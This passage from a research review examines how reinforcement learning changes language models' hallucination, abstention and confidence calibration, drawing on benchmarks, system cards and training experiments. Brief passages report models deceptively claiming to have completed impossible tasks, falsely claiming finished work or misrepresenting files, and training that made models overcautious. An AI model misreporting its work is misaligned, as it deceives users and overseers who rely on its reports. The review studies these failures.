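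*PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on questions about invented terms and entities, and found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in non-reasoning ones. The reasoning models were more likely to abstain when asked whether the thing existed, but failed substantially more often on questions that asked for a meaning, a date or a place. They may be better at checking a premise when the question draws attention to it, but more likely to accept a false one otherwise.

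### Turning reasoning on and off

Some models can answer with or without reasoning, so researchers can test the effect of reasoning without changing the network. *HalluWorld* (2026) did this with questions about a grid world whose true state is known. The table shows hallucination rates overall and in two of the paper's five categories.

| Model and reasoning | Overall | Causal questions | Uncertainty questions |
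|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, off | 4.8% | 24.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.5, low to high | 4.8–5.0% | 24.7–25.9% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, off | 7.2% | 19.7% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low to maximum | 7.7–8.1% | 24.0–27.1% | 1.1–1.3% |

GPT-5.5 made fewer errors on the uncertainty questions with reasoning turned on, which would be consistent with the model declining more readily after reasoning. But it could have improved by less than one percentage point. Reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly worse overall, mainly because of causal questions, and barely changed its results on uncertainty questions.

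*PhantomBench* likewise found that a larger reasoning budget did not raise the hallucination rate. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate was lower at medium effort than at low effort. But that model often exceeded the token limit at medium and high effort, so some of the apparent improvement may come from unfinished replies.

These results make it less likely that long reasoning by itself causes much of the hallucination in reasoning models. They provide little evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning, because the network has had the same training whether reasoning is on or off. If that training made the network more prone to guessing, it might guess in both modes.

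### System cards from GPT-5 to late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports SimpleQA results without web access for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. The last two columns below are derived in the same way as for o3.

| Model | Reasoning | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 44% | 52% | 4% | 54% |
| gpt-5-main | no | 46% | 47% | 7% | 51% |
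| o3 | yes | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking | yes | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | yes | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% |

In both generations, the large reasoning model gave fewer wrong answers than the non-reasoning one, so the claim that reasoning models hallucinate more doesn't hold here. The large reasoning models abstained slightly less, so the reduction came from answering more questions correctly. The smallest GPT-5 reasoning model and gpt-5-thinking-mini each abstained on more than half the questions, whereas o4-mini almost never abstained. About three-quarters of the answers the smallest model did give were still wrong.

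OpenAI also trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, such as coding without necessary network access, searching with a broken tool or answering a question about a missing image, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. On a test with missing images, OpenAI classed 9% of gpt-5-thinking's replies as deceptive, compared with 87% of o3's. On AbstentionBench, gpt-5-thinking's recall was 0.53, compared with 0.44 for o3. The improvement was far larger on the missing-image test, which closely resembled the training, than on AbstentionBench's broad set of unanswerable questions. The two models differ in many other ways, so we can't attribute this to the new rewards alone, but it's what we would expect if models learn to admit failure mostly in situations they have practiced.

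The same card reports that gpt-5-thinking had a hallucination rate 65% lower than o3's on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with web browsing. This rate is calculated per factual claim in the replies, not per question. A model could lower it by checking sources or leaving out doubtful details, without ever declining to answer.

The pattern from o1 to o3 reappeared in Anthropic's models in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes results on the public questions from AA-Omniscience. Mythos 5.1 abstained less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, which subtracts one point per error, was 0.57. This was slightly below Mythos 5's score but within the margin of error, so the extra right and wrong answers roughly cancelled out.

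Mythos 5.1 nevertheless improved on other measures that are also called hallucination. In Anthropic's automated audits, it was less likely than earlier Claude models to misrepresent the contents of files and messages or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Anthropic had also reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. A general statement that a model hallucinates less may therefore not indicate how often it guesses at facts.

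The Next Web (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%. These figures have no stated denominator, so they can't be compared with the SimpleQA or PersonQA results. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, which had the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience v1.1 at high reasoning effort, are clearer examples of reasoning models that abstain often.

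### What these comparisons can attribute to reinforcement learning

Most of the comparisons changed several things at once, and some did not involve a difference in reinforcement learning at all.

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| o1 and o3 | Model version and training, with reinforcement learning in both |
| o3 and o4-mini | Size, and possibly much else |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Reinforcement learning, reasoning examples and other post-training |
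| Llama 3.3 70B and its R1 distillation | Fine-tuning on reasoning examples |
| Tülu 3 before and after its last stage | Reinforcement learning on a particular set of tasks |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning off and on | Reasoning at the time of answering |

Only the Tülu 3 comparison comes close to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning. It supports the claim that rewarding correct answers can make a model worse at declining unanswerable questions, but the change could come as much from the choice of training tasks, which were math problems and checkable instructions, as from the reward. The comparison also covers only one training recipe and doesn't test whether the model guesses more at facts it doesn't know.

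The distilled models abstained less without any reinforcement learning of their own, so a reward for correct answers, the usual explanation, isn't necessary for the effect. They may have copied this behavior from R1, which was trained with such rewards, or they may have begun to abstain less because nearly all their new training examples ended in an answer. Comparing the released models can't distinguish these possibilities.

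Reinforcement learning for reasoning does not inevitably produce a model that answers everything, since OpenAI's small GPT-5 models and Google's Gemini 4 models all abstain often. Their developers have mostly not published what they did differently. OpenAI's rewards for admitting failure may partly explain why its models abstain, but OpenAI also changed the models' data and the rest of their training.

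Adding a single line to the prompt can also change an open model's abstention rate by tens of percentage points, so a gap between two models under one prompt may shrink or reverse under another. This matters most when a reasoning model and its counterpart use different chat formats, or when one of them is a base model that needs examples. To attribute a change in abstention to the reward, researchers have to train copies of the same model on the same questions, vary only how they score the answers, and test all the copies with the same prompts.

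## Training experiments with rewards that reduce or restore abstention

Several research groups have trained copies of small open models with different rules for scoring their replies. Changing the rules easily changes how often a model abstains, but getting it to abstain on the right questions is much harder.

### How a reward raises or lowers abstention

In reinforcement learning, a model generates replies, and a program or a second model scores each one. The training algorithm subtracts a baseline from this score, or reward, to get the reply's advantage. It then makes similar replies more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, samples several replies to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline.

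Suppose a model gives eight replies to one question. Two are right, four are wrong and two are abstentions. The table shows the advantages under two scoring rules.

| Rewards | Average reward | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention | Average of the six attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 1, wrong 0, abstention 0 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.083 |
| Right 1, wrong −1, abstention 0 | −0.25 | +1.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 | −0.083 |

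Under the first rule, a wrong answer and an abstention have the same advantage. But attempts have a positive advantage on average because some of them succeed, so training shifts probability from abstaining to attempting. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the average advantage of attempts becomes negative, and training favors abstention.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive the general formula for the expected advantage of abstaining. It subtracts the average reward for attempting an answer from the reward for abstaining, then multiplies the result by the share of replies that attempt an answer. Under the first rule, this gives 0.75 × (0 − 1/3) = −0.25. The advantage changes sign when the penalty equals p/(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on the question. This is the same threshold rule as before, except that the model doesn't have to estimate its own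 confidence, because the algorithm measures its success rate by sampling.

If all six attempts are wrong, the first rule gives every reply a reward of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the question has no direct effect on the model. A reward for accuracy therefore doesn't directly discourage abstention on questions the model never gets right. Abstention can still disappear on those questions, because training on easier ones changes the same network. Under the second rule, each abstention would have an advantage of +0.75 when all six attempts are wrong.

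Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same models under both rules in *TruthRL*. (Their accuracy reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, which leads to the same training because GRPO compares rewards within a group and rescales them.) The table shows average results on four factual question sets, without retrieved documents. The abstention rate is what remains after subtracting the rates of right and wrong answers from 100%.

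| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Llama, accuracy reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 37% |
| Llama, penalty for errors | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| Llama, "I don't know" examples | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no extra training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
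| Qwen, accuracy reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
| Qwen, penalty for errors | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |
| Qwen, "I don't know" examples | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 46% |

The accuracy reward almost eliminated abstention in both models, as expected from the arithmetic. This is much better evidence of the reward's effect than the comparison of o1 with o3, because only the reward differed.

For the rows labeled "I don't know" examples, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They sampled 256 replies to each training question and made "I don't know" the target reply if none was right. Llama then abstained about as often as it did after training with the penalty, so the two versions would look equally good if judged by abstention rate alone. But the fine-tuned version's remaining answers were no more accurate than before, and it lost more than a third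 of its right answers.

### Unanswerable problems and the "hallucination tax"

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how rewarding accuracy affects models' responses to questions that have no answer. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train three Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but only right answers earned a reward.

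The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini to make solvable problems unanswerable. In one problem, a number is erased from a set of consecutive integers, and the task is to find it from the average of the rest. The altered version no longer specifies where the set begins, so many answers fit. After ordinary training, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Training reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by more than 80% in some cases. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8% on one set of word problems. Across three sets of unanswerable questions, no trained model abstained more than 16% of the time, and most of them almost never abstained.

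The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only "I don't know" on those problems. Each cell in the table below compares ordinary training with this mixture. The first three columns give abstention rates on unanswerable questions, and the last two give accuracy on solvable problems.

| Model | Word problems | Altered competition problems | Factual questions | GSM8K accuracy | AMC 2023 accuracy |
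|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The smallest model learned to abstain reliably only when at least 30% of the problems were unanswerable. Larger shares also lowered accuracy on solvable problems. When half the problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

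The factual questions came from SelfAware, a set of 1,032 questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. The large increases show that the training affected more than mathematics. This test can't establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge. All five sets of answerable questions were mathematical, so a model that had started replying "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100% on SelfAware. They also didn't test facts that a model happens not to know.

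The reward is another reason for doubt. On a solvable problem, abstaining and being wrong both earn 0, so training never rewards a model for abstaining on a solvable problem that is too hard for it. A model's expected reward is highest if it abstains whenever the problem is more likely to be unanswerable than its answer is to be right. It would then abstain on some hard problems that have solutions, which may be why accuracy fell further on the AMC competition than on GSM8K's grade-school problems, though AMC 2023 has only 40 questions. Some of the training data may also have been mislabeled, since about 13% of o3-mini's alterations failed a manual check.

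### Penalties and collapse into silence

Training on unanswerable problems teaches a model to look for flaws in the question. A penalty for wrong answers also discourages guessing when the question is sound but the model doesn't know the answer. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) propose reinforced hesitation, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles for each of six values of L from 0 to 20. In each puzzle, five to seven islanders make statements about each other, and the model must work out which of them always lie and which always tell the truth.

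The copy trained without a penalty answered nearly everything and got 84% right. The copy trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and about 95% of its answers were right. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on about 40% of all puzzles, and more than 99% of its answers were right. The copies trained with a penalty had clearly learned something about which puzzles they could solve.

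When Mohamadi and colleagues asked the copy trained at L = 1 again each time it abstained, up to 64 times, its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, while abstention fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. About four-fifths of the newly answered puzzles were right, well above the threshold of 50%. This shows that many abstentions reflected one attempt rather than a stable limit on what the model could solve. The first abstentions weren't necessarily mistakes, because the model may have abstained when one line of reasoning failed and answered when another succeeded.

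Each copy's tendency to abstain suited only some penalties. The copy trained without a penalty scored 0.84 points per puzzle when errors lost nothing and −2.36 when each lost 20 points. The copy trained at L = 5 scored 0.66 and 0.55 under the same two conditions. The copy trained at L = 20 abstained on everything and scored 0 at every penalty. Because the copy trained at L = 10 scored 0.56 when errors lost 20 points, a better policy than always abstaining existed at that penalty, but training at L = 20 failed to find it. The L = 10 copy had also come close to always abstaining. After 80 training steps it abstained on more than 90% of the easier puzzles, but this rate later fell to about 10%. All the training and test puzzles were of one type, so the experiment did not test whether the tendency to abstain carries over to other subjects.

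Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, give an explanation for this kind of collapse. A model's tendency to answer is partly shared across questions. If answering everything would lose points on average, the penalty pushes that shared tendency down, even on questions the model knows. Learning then slows, because each update is proportional to a(1 − a), where a is the probability of answering. That factor is 0.25 when a = 0.5 but about 0.001 when a = 0.001. Developers usually add a second penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which should pull the model back toward answering, but that pull shrinks by the same factor.

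The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy trivia questions, which it mostly knew, and hard ones, which it mostly didn't. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering 500 questions it knew well fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 in all three runs. When forced to answer, it still got 94% to 97% of them right. In control runs, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering the easy ones, so its errors on hard questions had caused it to stop answering easy ones. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter version stopped answering just as fast, answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps, and then started answering again.

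Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar limit on grade-school mathematics. Their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was right about 70% of the time before this training, so answering every problem would break even at a penalty of about 2.3. At a penalty of about 3, the trained model still answered at least 60% of new problems, but at about 9 it answered almost none. A penalty of 9 makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 90%. A model that is right 70% of the time overall probably solves some problems more reliably than that, and it should have kept answering those if it could identify them. Instead, the training seems to have produced one decision for all the problems, based on the model's average accuracy.

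A model's knowledge can also survive training in the opposite direction, toward unsupported claims. In another of their experiments, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded a model for asserting that a conclusion followed from a list of facts and rules, even when it gave no valid proof. Ten trained models learned to claim that most invalid conclusions followed. After training, a linear probe fitted to the hidden states before training still separated valid from invalid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

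Standard GRPO can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty for wrong answers, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose one of eight replies attempts an answer and the other seven abstain. The attempt's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. When attempts are this rare, training encourages an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, so the effective confidence threshold is 0.5 regardless of the penalty. With a penalty of 9, a model would learn to answer some questions at 60% confidence when it should abstain below 90%.

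*TruthRL* used a penalty of 1, for which the threshold is 0.5 anyway. Che and colleagues suggest that it avoided these problems partly for this reason and partly because its training questions may have been easy enough that answering earned more reward on average than abstaining.

### Training with the threshold in the prompt

A developer could avoid training a separate model for each penalty by stating the threshold, t, in the prompt and varying it during training. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried this with Qwen3-14B on 504 TriviaQA questions, at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. A right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong answer lost t and an abstention earned 0, which is the usual penalty rule with every score multiplied by 1 − t. A control version's prompts stated the same varying thresholds, but its rewards always used t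 = 0.75.

They also trained a separate selector, a copy of the model that judges whether a proposed answer is right. A program released the answer only if the selector's calibrated probability was above t. The table gives coverage on the same 200 TriviaQA questions at four thresholds.

| Method | t = 0.60 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.90 | t = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, threshold in prompt | 78.0% | 78.0% | 75.5% | 75.0% |
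| Trained, reward follows threshold | 29.8% | 30.3% | 26.5% | 24.5% |
| Trained, reward fixed at 0.75 | 46.3% | 47.5% | 43.7% | 43.0% |
| Separate selector | 45.7% | 33.5% | 10.3% | 1.3% |

Training lowered coverage at every threshold, but coverage still varied little from one threshold to another. On the main test of 2,000 questions, raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by 2.0 points when the reward followed the threshold and by 2.2 points when it didn't. Making the reward depend on the threshold therefore did not visibly make coverage more sensitive to it.

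The trained model became more selective. The error rate among its answers fell from 43% to 22%, so it learned more than a general reluctance to answer. Its average score was higher than the control's, but it scored lower than the control in at least one of the three training runs.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported a similar failure in mathematics. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with a threshold t drawn at random between 0 and 1, and with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. On the AIME 2024 competition, abstention hardly depended on the stated threshold. At t = 0, where the model should always answer, it declined some problems and often scored below a version trained on correctness alone. At t = 1, where it should never answer, it still gave wrong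 answers.

The way GRPO compares replies may be part of the problem. Suppose all eight replies to a question are answers and three are right. Under the reward used by Terven and colleagues, the average is 3/8 − t, so a right answer has an advantage of 0.625 whatever t is. The threshold directly affects learning only in groups that contain both answers and abstentions. The original Qwen3-14B answered 79% of the main test questions, so many groups may have contained no abstentions. Methods that reward abstaining have the same difficulty, because a model that never abstains doesn't receive the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the abstention reward, r, with rewards of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which puts the threshold at (1 + r)/2. According to Terven and colleagues, that work was hampered by limited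 exploration on open-ended tasks.

Despite these failures, a model may still be able to follow a threshold. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 on examples of the desired decision at each threshold, and the model then responded strongly to the threshold except when the prompt asked for a short reply.

### Taking the decision to abstain out of training

After that failure, Wu and colleagues changed the task. The model always answered and stated a confidence p, and a program withheld the answer if p was below the user's threshold t. The reward was the average of the threshold-based score, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, over all values of t. A right answer earns 2p − p² and a wrong one loses p². At 80% confidence, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64. The reward equals one point for a right answer, or zero for a wrong one, minus the squared error used in the Brier score, so better answers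 and more accurate confidence both raise it.

The training used mathematics problems, and the models were then tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions of a kind not covered in training. The last column of the table below gives a smoothed expected calibration error (ECE).

| Test and training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
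|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME, original model | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| BeyondAIME, correctness reward | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| BeyondAIME, confidence reward | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| SimpleQA, original model | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| SimpleQA, confidence reward | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.46 |

On BeyondAIME, the model's AUROC was well above GPT-5's 0.71, although its accuracy was much lower than GPT-5's. On SimpleQA, its confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones even though its factual knowledge had not increased. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a model can learn something general about its own reliability, which Wu and colleagues call a transferable skill.

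The level of confidence transferred much less well than the ranking. With a cutoff of 50%, the program made the right decision on 54% of the SimpleQA questions, either by releasing a right answer or by withholding a wrong one. Withholding every answer would have been the right decision on 94%. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the program would have scored about −40 points per 100 questions, so a user would need to recalibrate it before relying on its abstentions on factual questions.

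Che and colleagues also recommend separating confidence from the decision to abstain, because a model that always answers in training can't learn to stop answering. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer every question in the mixture that had previously led it to stop answering, and trained a small classifier on its hidden state to predict whether each answer was right. Coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%.

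With the selector of Terven and colleagues, a separate program also handles abstention. On TriviaQA, averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector released 31% of the answers with an error rate of 14.5%, while the original model's calibrated P(True) released 20% with an error rate of 23%. But on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions, 43% of the answers the selector released were wrong, and it scored slightly below always abstaining. It still ranked answers better than P(True) there, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.65. Part of the poor result arose because the program that checked answers had rejected some correct ones. After a partial manual correction, the selector's score was still slightly negative but no longer clearly different from zero.

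### Overcautious long answers

In an essay or an explanation, a model can avoid errors by leaving things out, without writing "I don't know". Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, rewarded two models only when a long answer contained no unsupported sentence. The share of Qwen3-4B's answers that met this standard rose from 21% to 41%, but the average number of factual sentences fell from 16.0 to 11.7, and the model's score for covering the points a good answer should include fell from 0.46 to 0.33. For a small Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the share rose from 21% to 51%, while the coverage score fell from 0.36 to 0.16.

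The models also became more cautious in tasks where caution had no purpose. Qwen's win rate in creative writing against a fixed rival fell from 21% to 11%. The original reward penalized unsupported sentences but not missing information, so the models learned to write less. When Wang and colleagues also rewarded required content and overall answer quality, the share of fully supported answers rose less than under the original reward, to 27%, but the coverage score rose to 0.50 and the win rate to 29%.

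## What reinforcement learning does to token probabilities and stated confidence

Rewarding only correct answers discourages abstention, but the reward doesn't depend on token probabilities or stated confidence. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the model gave it a probability of 0.6 or 0.99, and whether the model wrote that it was 60% or 99% sure. Training can still change both measures as a side effect, though not necessarily in line with changes in abstention.

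### The answer token repeats the reasoning

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou et al., 2026) measured the probability of the single token that gives the answer, such as "A" or "Unsafe", in three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers had not yet given them any reinforcement learning of their own. The researchers sampled 64 replies to each question in two datasets, one of commonsense questions and one of messages to classify as safe or unsafe. In at least 94% of the replies, the answer token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right.

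To find out what this probability measures, they took a question on which the model had chosen one label and replaced its reasoning with reasoning that had led to a different label on another question from the same dataset. In 92% to 100% of cases, the model switched to the label that the inserted reasoning supported, again with a probability close to 1. The probability therefore measures how clearly the reasoning leads to a label, and is little evidence of whether the label is right.

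Because the inserted reasoning concerned a different question, it wasn't a plausible argument for the new label. If the reasoning ended by naming that label, the model may have just copied it. The experiment is strong evidence that the answer token repeats a conclusion, but weaker evidence about how a model would respond to a persuasive but wrong argument about the question it was asked.

The model's uncertainty may instead lie in which chain of reasoning it writes. The overall probability of an answer a is

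P(a) = Σ P(chain) × P(a | chain),

summed over every chain the model could write. Suppose 60% of a model's chains on the Serra question end in 1961 and 40% end in 1969. If the answer is certain once the chain is complete, the token probability is 1 every time, although the model gives 1961 in only 60% of samples. This would explain how o1-preview could repeat its answers about as often as they were right, as Wei and colleagues found on SimpleQA.

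### How much reinforcement learning adds

Yaldiz and colleagues then trained the models with GRPO, rewarding only right answers. On CommonsenseQA, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 67% to 74% and its ECE fell from 0.30 to 0.24. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives 97% before training and 98% after. ECE fell because more answers were right, but the model remained almost certain of its wrong ones. According to the researchers, this is because reinforcement learning can only make sampled replies more or less common, and almost no samples had a moderate probability to reinforce.

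Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions lowered ECE to 0.07, with 69% accuracy. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the fine-tuned model answered directly, with no reasoning to copy an answer from.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with GRPO, with the model's long-reasoning mode turned off. On the AIME 2024 competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. With a mean and variance like these, at most about one answer in seven can have a confidence below 0.9, so a program that withheld every answer below 0.9 would release most of the answers, although only about 42% were right.

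It is less clear that calibration got worse. Averaged over five math tests, the ECE of the token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248 as accuracy rose from 49% to 60%. Ma and colleagues base their claim that calibration worsened on another measure, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By its formula, this measure is a part of ECE and can't exceed it, but both reported values do. The fall in AUROC from 0.796 to 0.749 is better evidence of harm, since it means the probabilities became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

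The same paper offers a proof that rewarding correctness leads a model to put all its probability on one reply, but the proof shows only that the reward permits such extreme confidence. Spreading the probability over several correct replies earns exactly the same reward.

Training the answer token directly improves calibration. Yaldiz and colleagues added a loss that pushes the token's probability toward 1 when the answer is right and toward an even split among the options when it is wrong. On CommonsenseQA, this lowered the smallest model's ECE from 0.24 to 0.16 with no loss of accuracy. However, this loss can't produce perfect calibration. If the model is right with probability p and there are K options, the loss is lowest when the token's probability is p + (1 − p)/K. With two options and a 60% chance of being right, the target is therefore 80%.

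### Preference optimization and temperature

Preference optimization, which usually comes before outcome-based reinforcement learning, also makes token probabilities more extreme. Moon compared four open models before and after this stage on 500 multiple-choice questions from a corrected version of MMLU. Overconfidence, the average probability of the chosen option minus accuracy, rose in all four models, by 0.093 on average, while accuracy hardly changed.

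Temperature scaling removed most of the difference. After scaling, calibration error changed by −0.015 to +0.006 from one stage to the next, and AUROC by −0.016 to +0.007. Preference optimization therefore sharpened the probabilities but barely changed their order.

After preference optimization, all four models scored higher under the open rubric, which states the scoring rule, even though they had become more overconfident. The confidence figures come from multiple-choice questions and the scores from short free-text answers, so overconfidence on one task poorly predicted decisions on the other. The figure of 0.093 also isn't an estimate of the effect of outcome-based reinforcement learning, since preference optimization rewards preferred replies rather than correct ones.

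### Better stated confidence, fewer abstentions

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, compared the stated confidence of instruction-tuned models, models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The table shows their results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Average confidence is again the sum of accuracy and ECE, so it is approximate. The last column gives the number of questions each model declined on two factual tests, SimpleQA and FreshQA.

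| Model | AIME accuracy | ECE | Average confidence | AUROC | Factual questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 11% | 0.76 | 87% | 0.67 | 1,136 |
| 14B, distilled | 47% | 0.34 | 81% | 0.85 | 102 |
| DeepCoder-14B, reinforcement learning | 58% | 0.22 | 80% | 0.87 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, instruction-tuned | 10% | 0.75 | 85% | 0.70 | 2,492 |
| 32B, distilled | 66% | 0.24 | 90% | 0.81 | 76 |
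| Skywork-32B, reinforcement learning | 51% | 0.18 | 70% | 0.93 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3, instruction-tuned | 23% | 0.57 | 80% | 0.80 | 480 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning | 68% | 0.14 | 82% | 0.94 | 81 |

Stated calibration improved at every step, mostly because accuracy rose closer to stated confidence. Average stated confidence was about 80% for both DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which was far too high for V3 but only somewhat too high for R1. Skywork was the exception. It was less accurate than the distilled model it started from, and its calibration improved because its stated confidence was about 20 points lower. The higher AUROCs show that stated confidence also became better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones on these problems.

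Abstention on factual questions almost disappeared in the reasoning models, which were usually wrong when they attempted questions that the instruction-tuned models had declined. On those questions, DeepCoder and Skywork were right about 3% of the time but stated an average confidence of about 70%. R1 was right 11% of the time and stated about 48%.

Reinforcement learning probably isn't the cause at 14B and 32B, because the distilled models already abstained almost as rarely. They were built from pretrained base models, so they lacked whatever the instruction-tuned models had learned about declining to answer. The reasoning models may also have followed the prompt's request for a "best guess" more literally.

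Stated confidence did worse in a more controlled experiment. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion- and a 30-billion-parameter model on math problems, starting each method from the same checkpoint. When only right answers earned a reward, stated calibration worsened on GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA at both sizes. The 7B model's ECE rose from 0.42 to 0.61 on GPQA and from 0.72 to 0.79 on SimpleQA. On math, its AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.50, so its stated confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy changed little in these runs, whereas a large gain in accuracy could have hidden the harm to calibration in the models that Zeng and colleagues compared.

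Mei and colleagues found that ECE was lowest on the tests where models were most accurate, which is what would happen if models stated high confidence on every question. The four reasoning models they tested, released between December 2024 and February 2025, often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. When two of the models reasoned for longer, accuracy rose and ECE fell on GPQA's science questions, but on SimpleQA's factual questions accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose more than accuracy did. Reasoning can solve a science problem but can't supply a missing fact, so on factual questions it may only add support for a wrong guess. Asking a model to look for flaws in its reasoning improved the calibration of o3-mini and R1 but worsened that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

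### Why stated values collapse onto a few numbers

A developer can reward accurate stated confidence directly, but the model has to state a variety of confidence values so that their rewards can be compared. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled replies from three models before reinforcement learning and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. They show that the training update for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model writes it. If a model writes "30%" once in a thousand replies, training barely changes how often it writes that value, even where it would be accurate. For the same reason, a model that has stopped answering does not start again through training.

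Stated confidence also clusters on a few values. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effective number of values a model uses, which is 2 if it writes 90% for half its answers and 95% for the rest. This number stayed in single digits before training, after training for correctness, and even after training for calibration.

Fan and colleagues recovered some of the lost detail from the output probabilities. They averaged over the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the number it wrote. For a model trained with GRPO on math, this raised AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864 without retraining.

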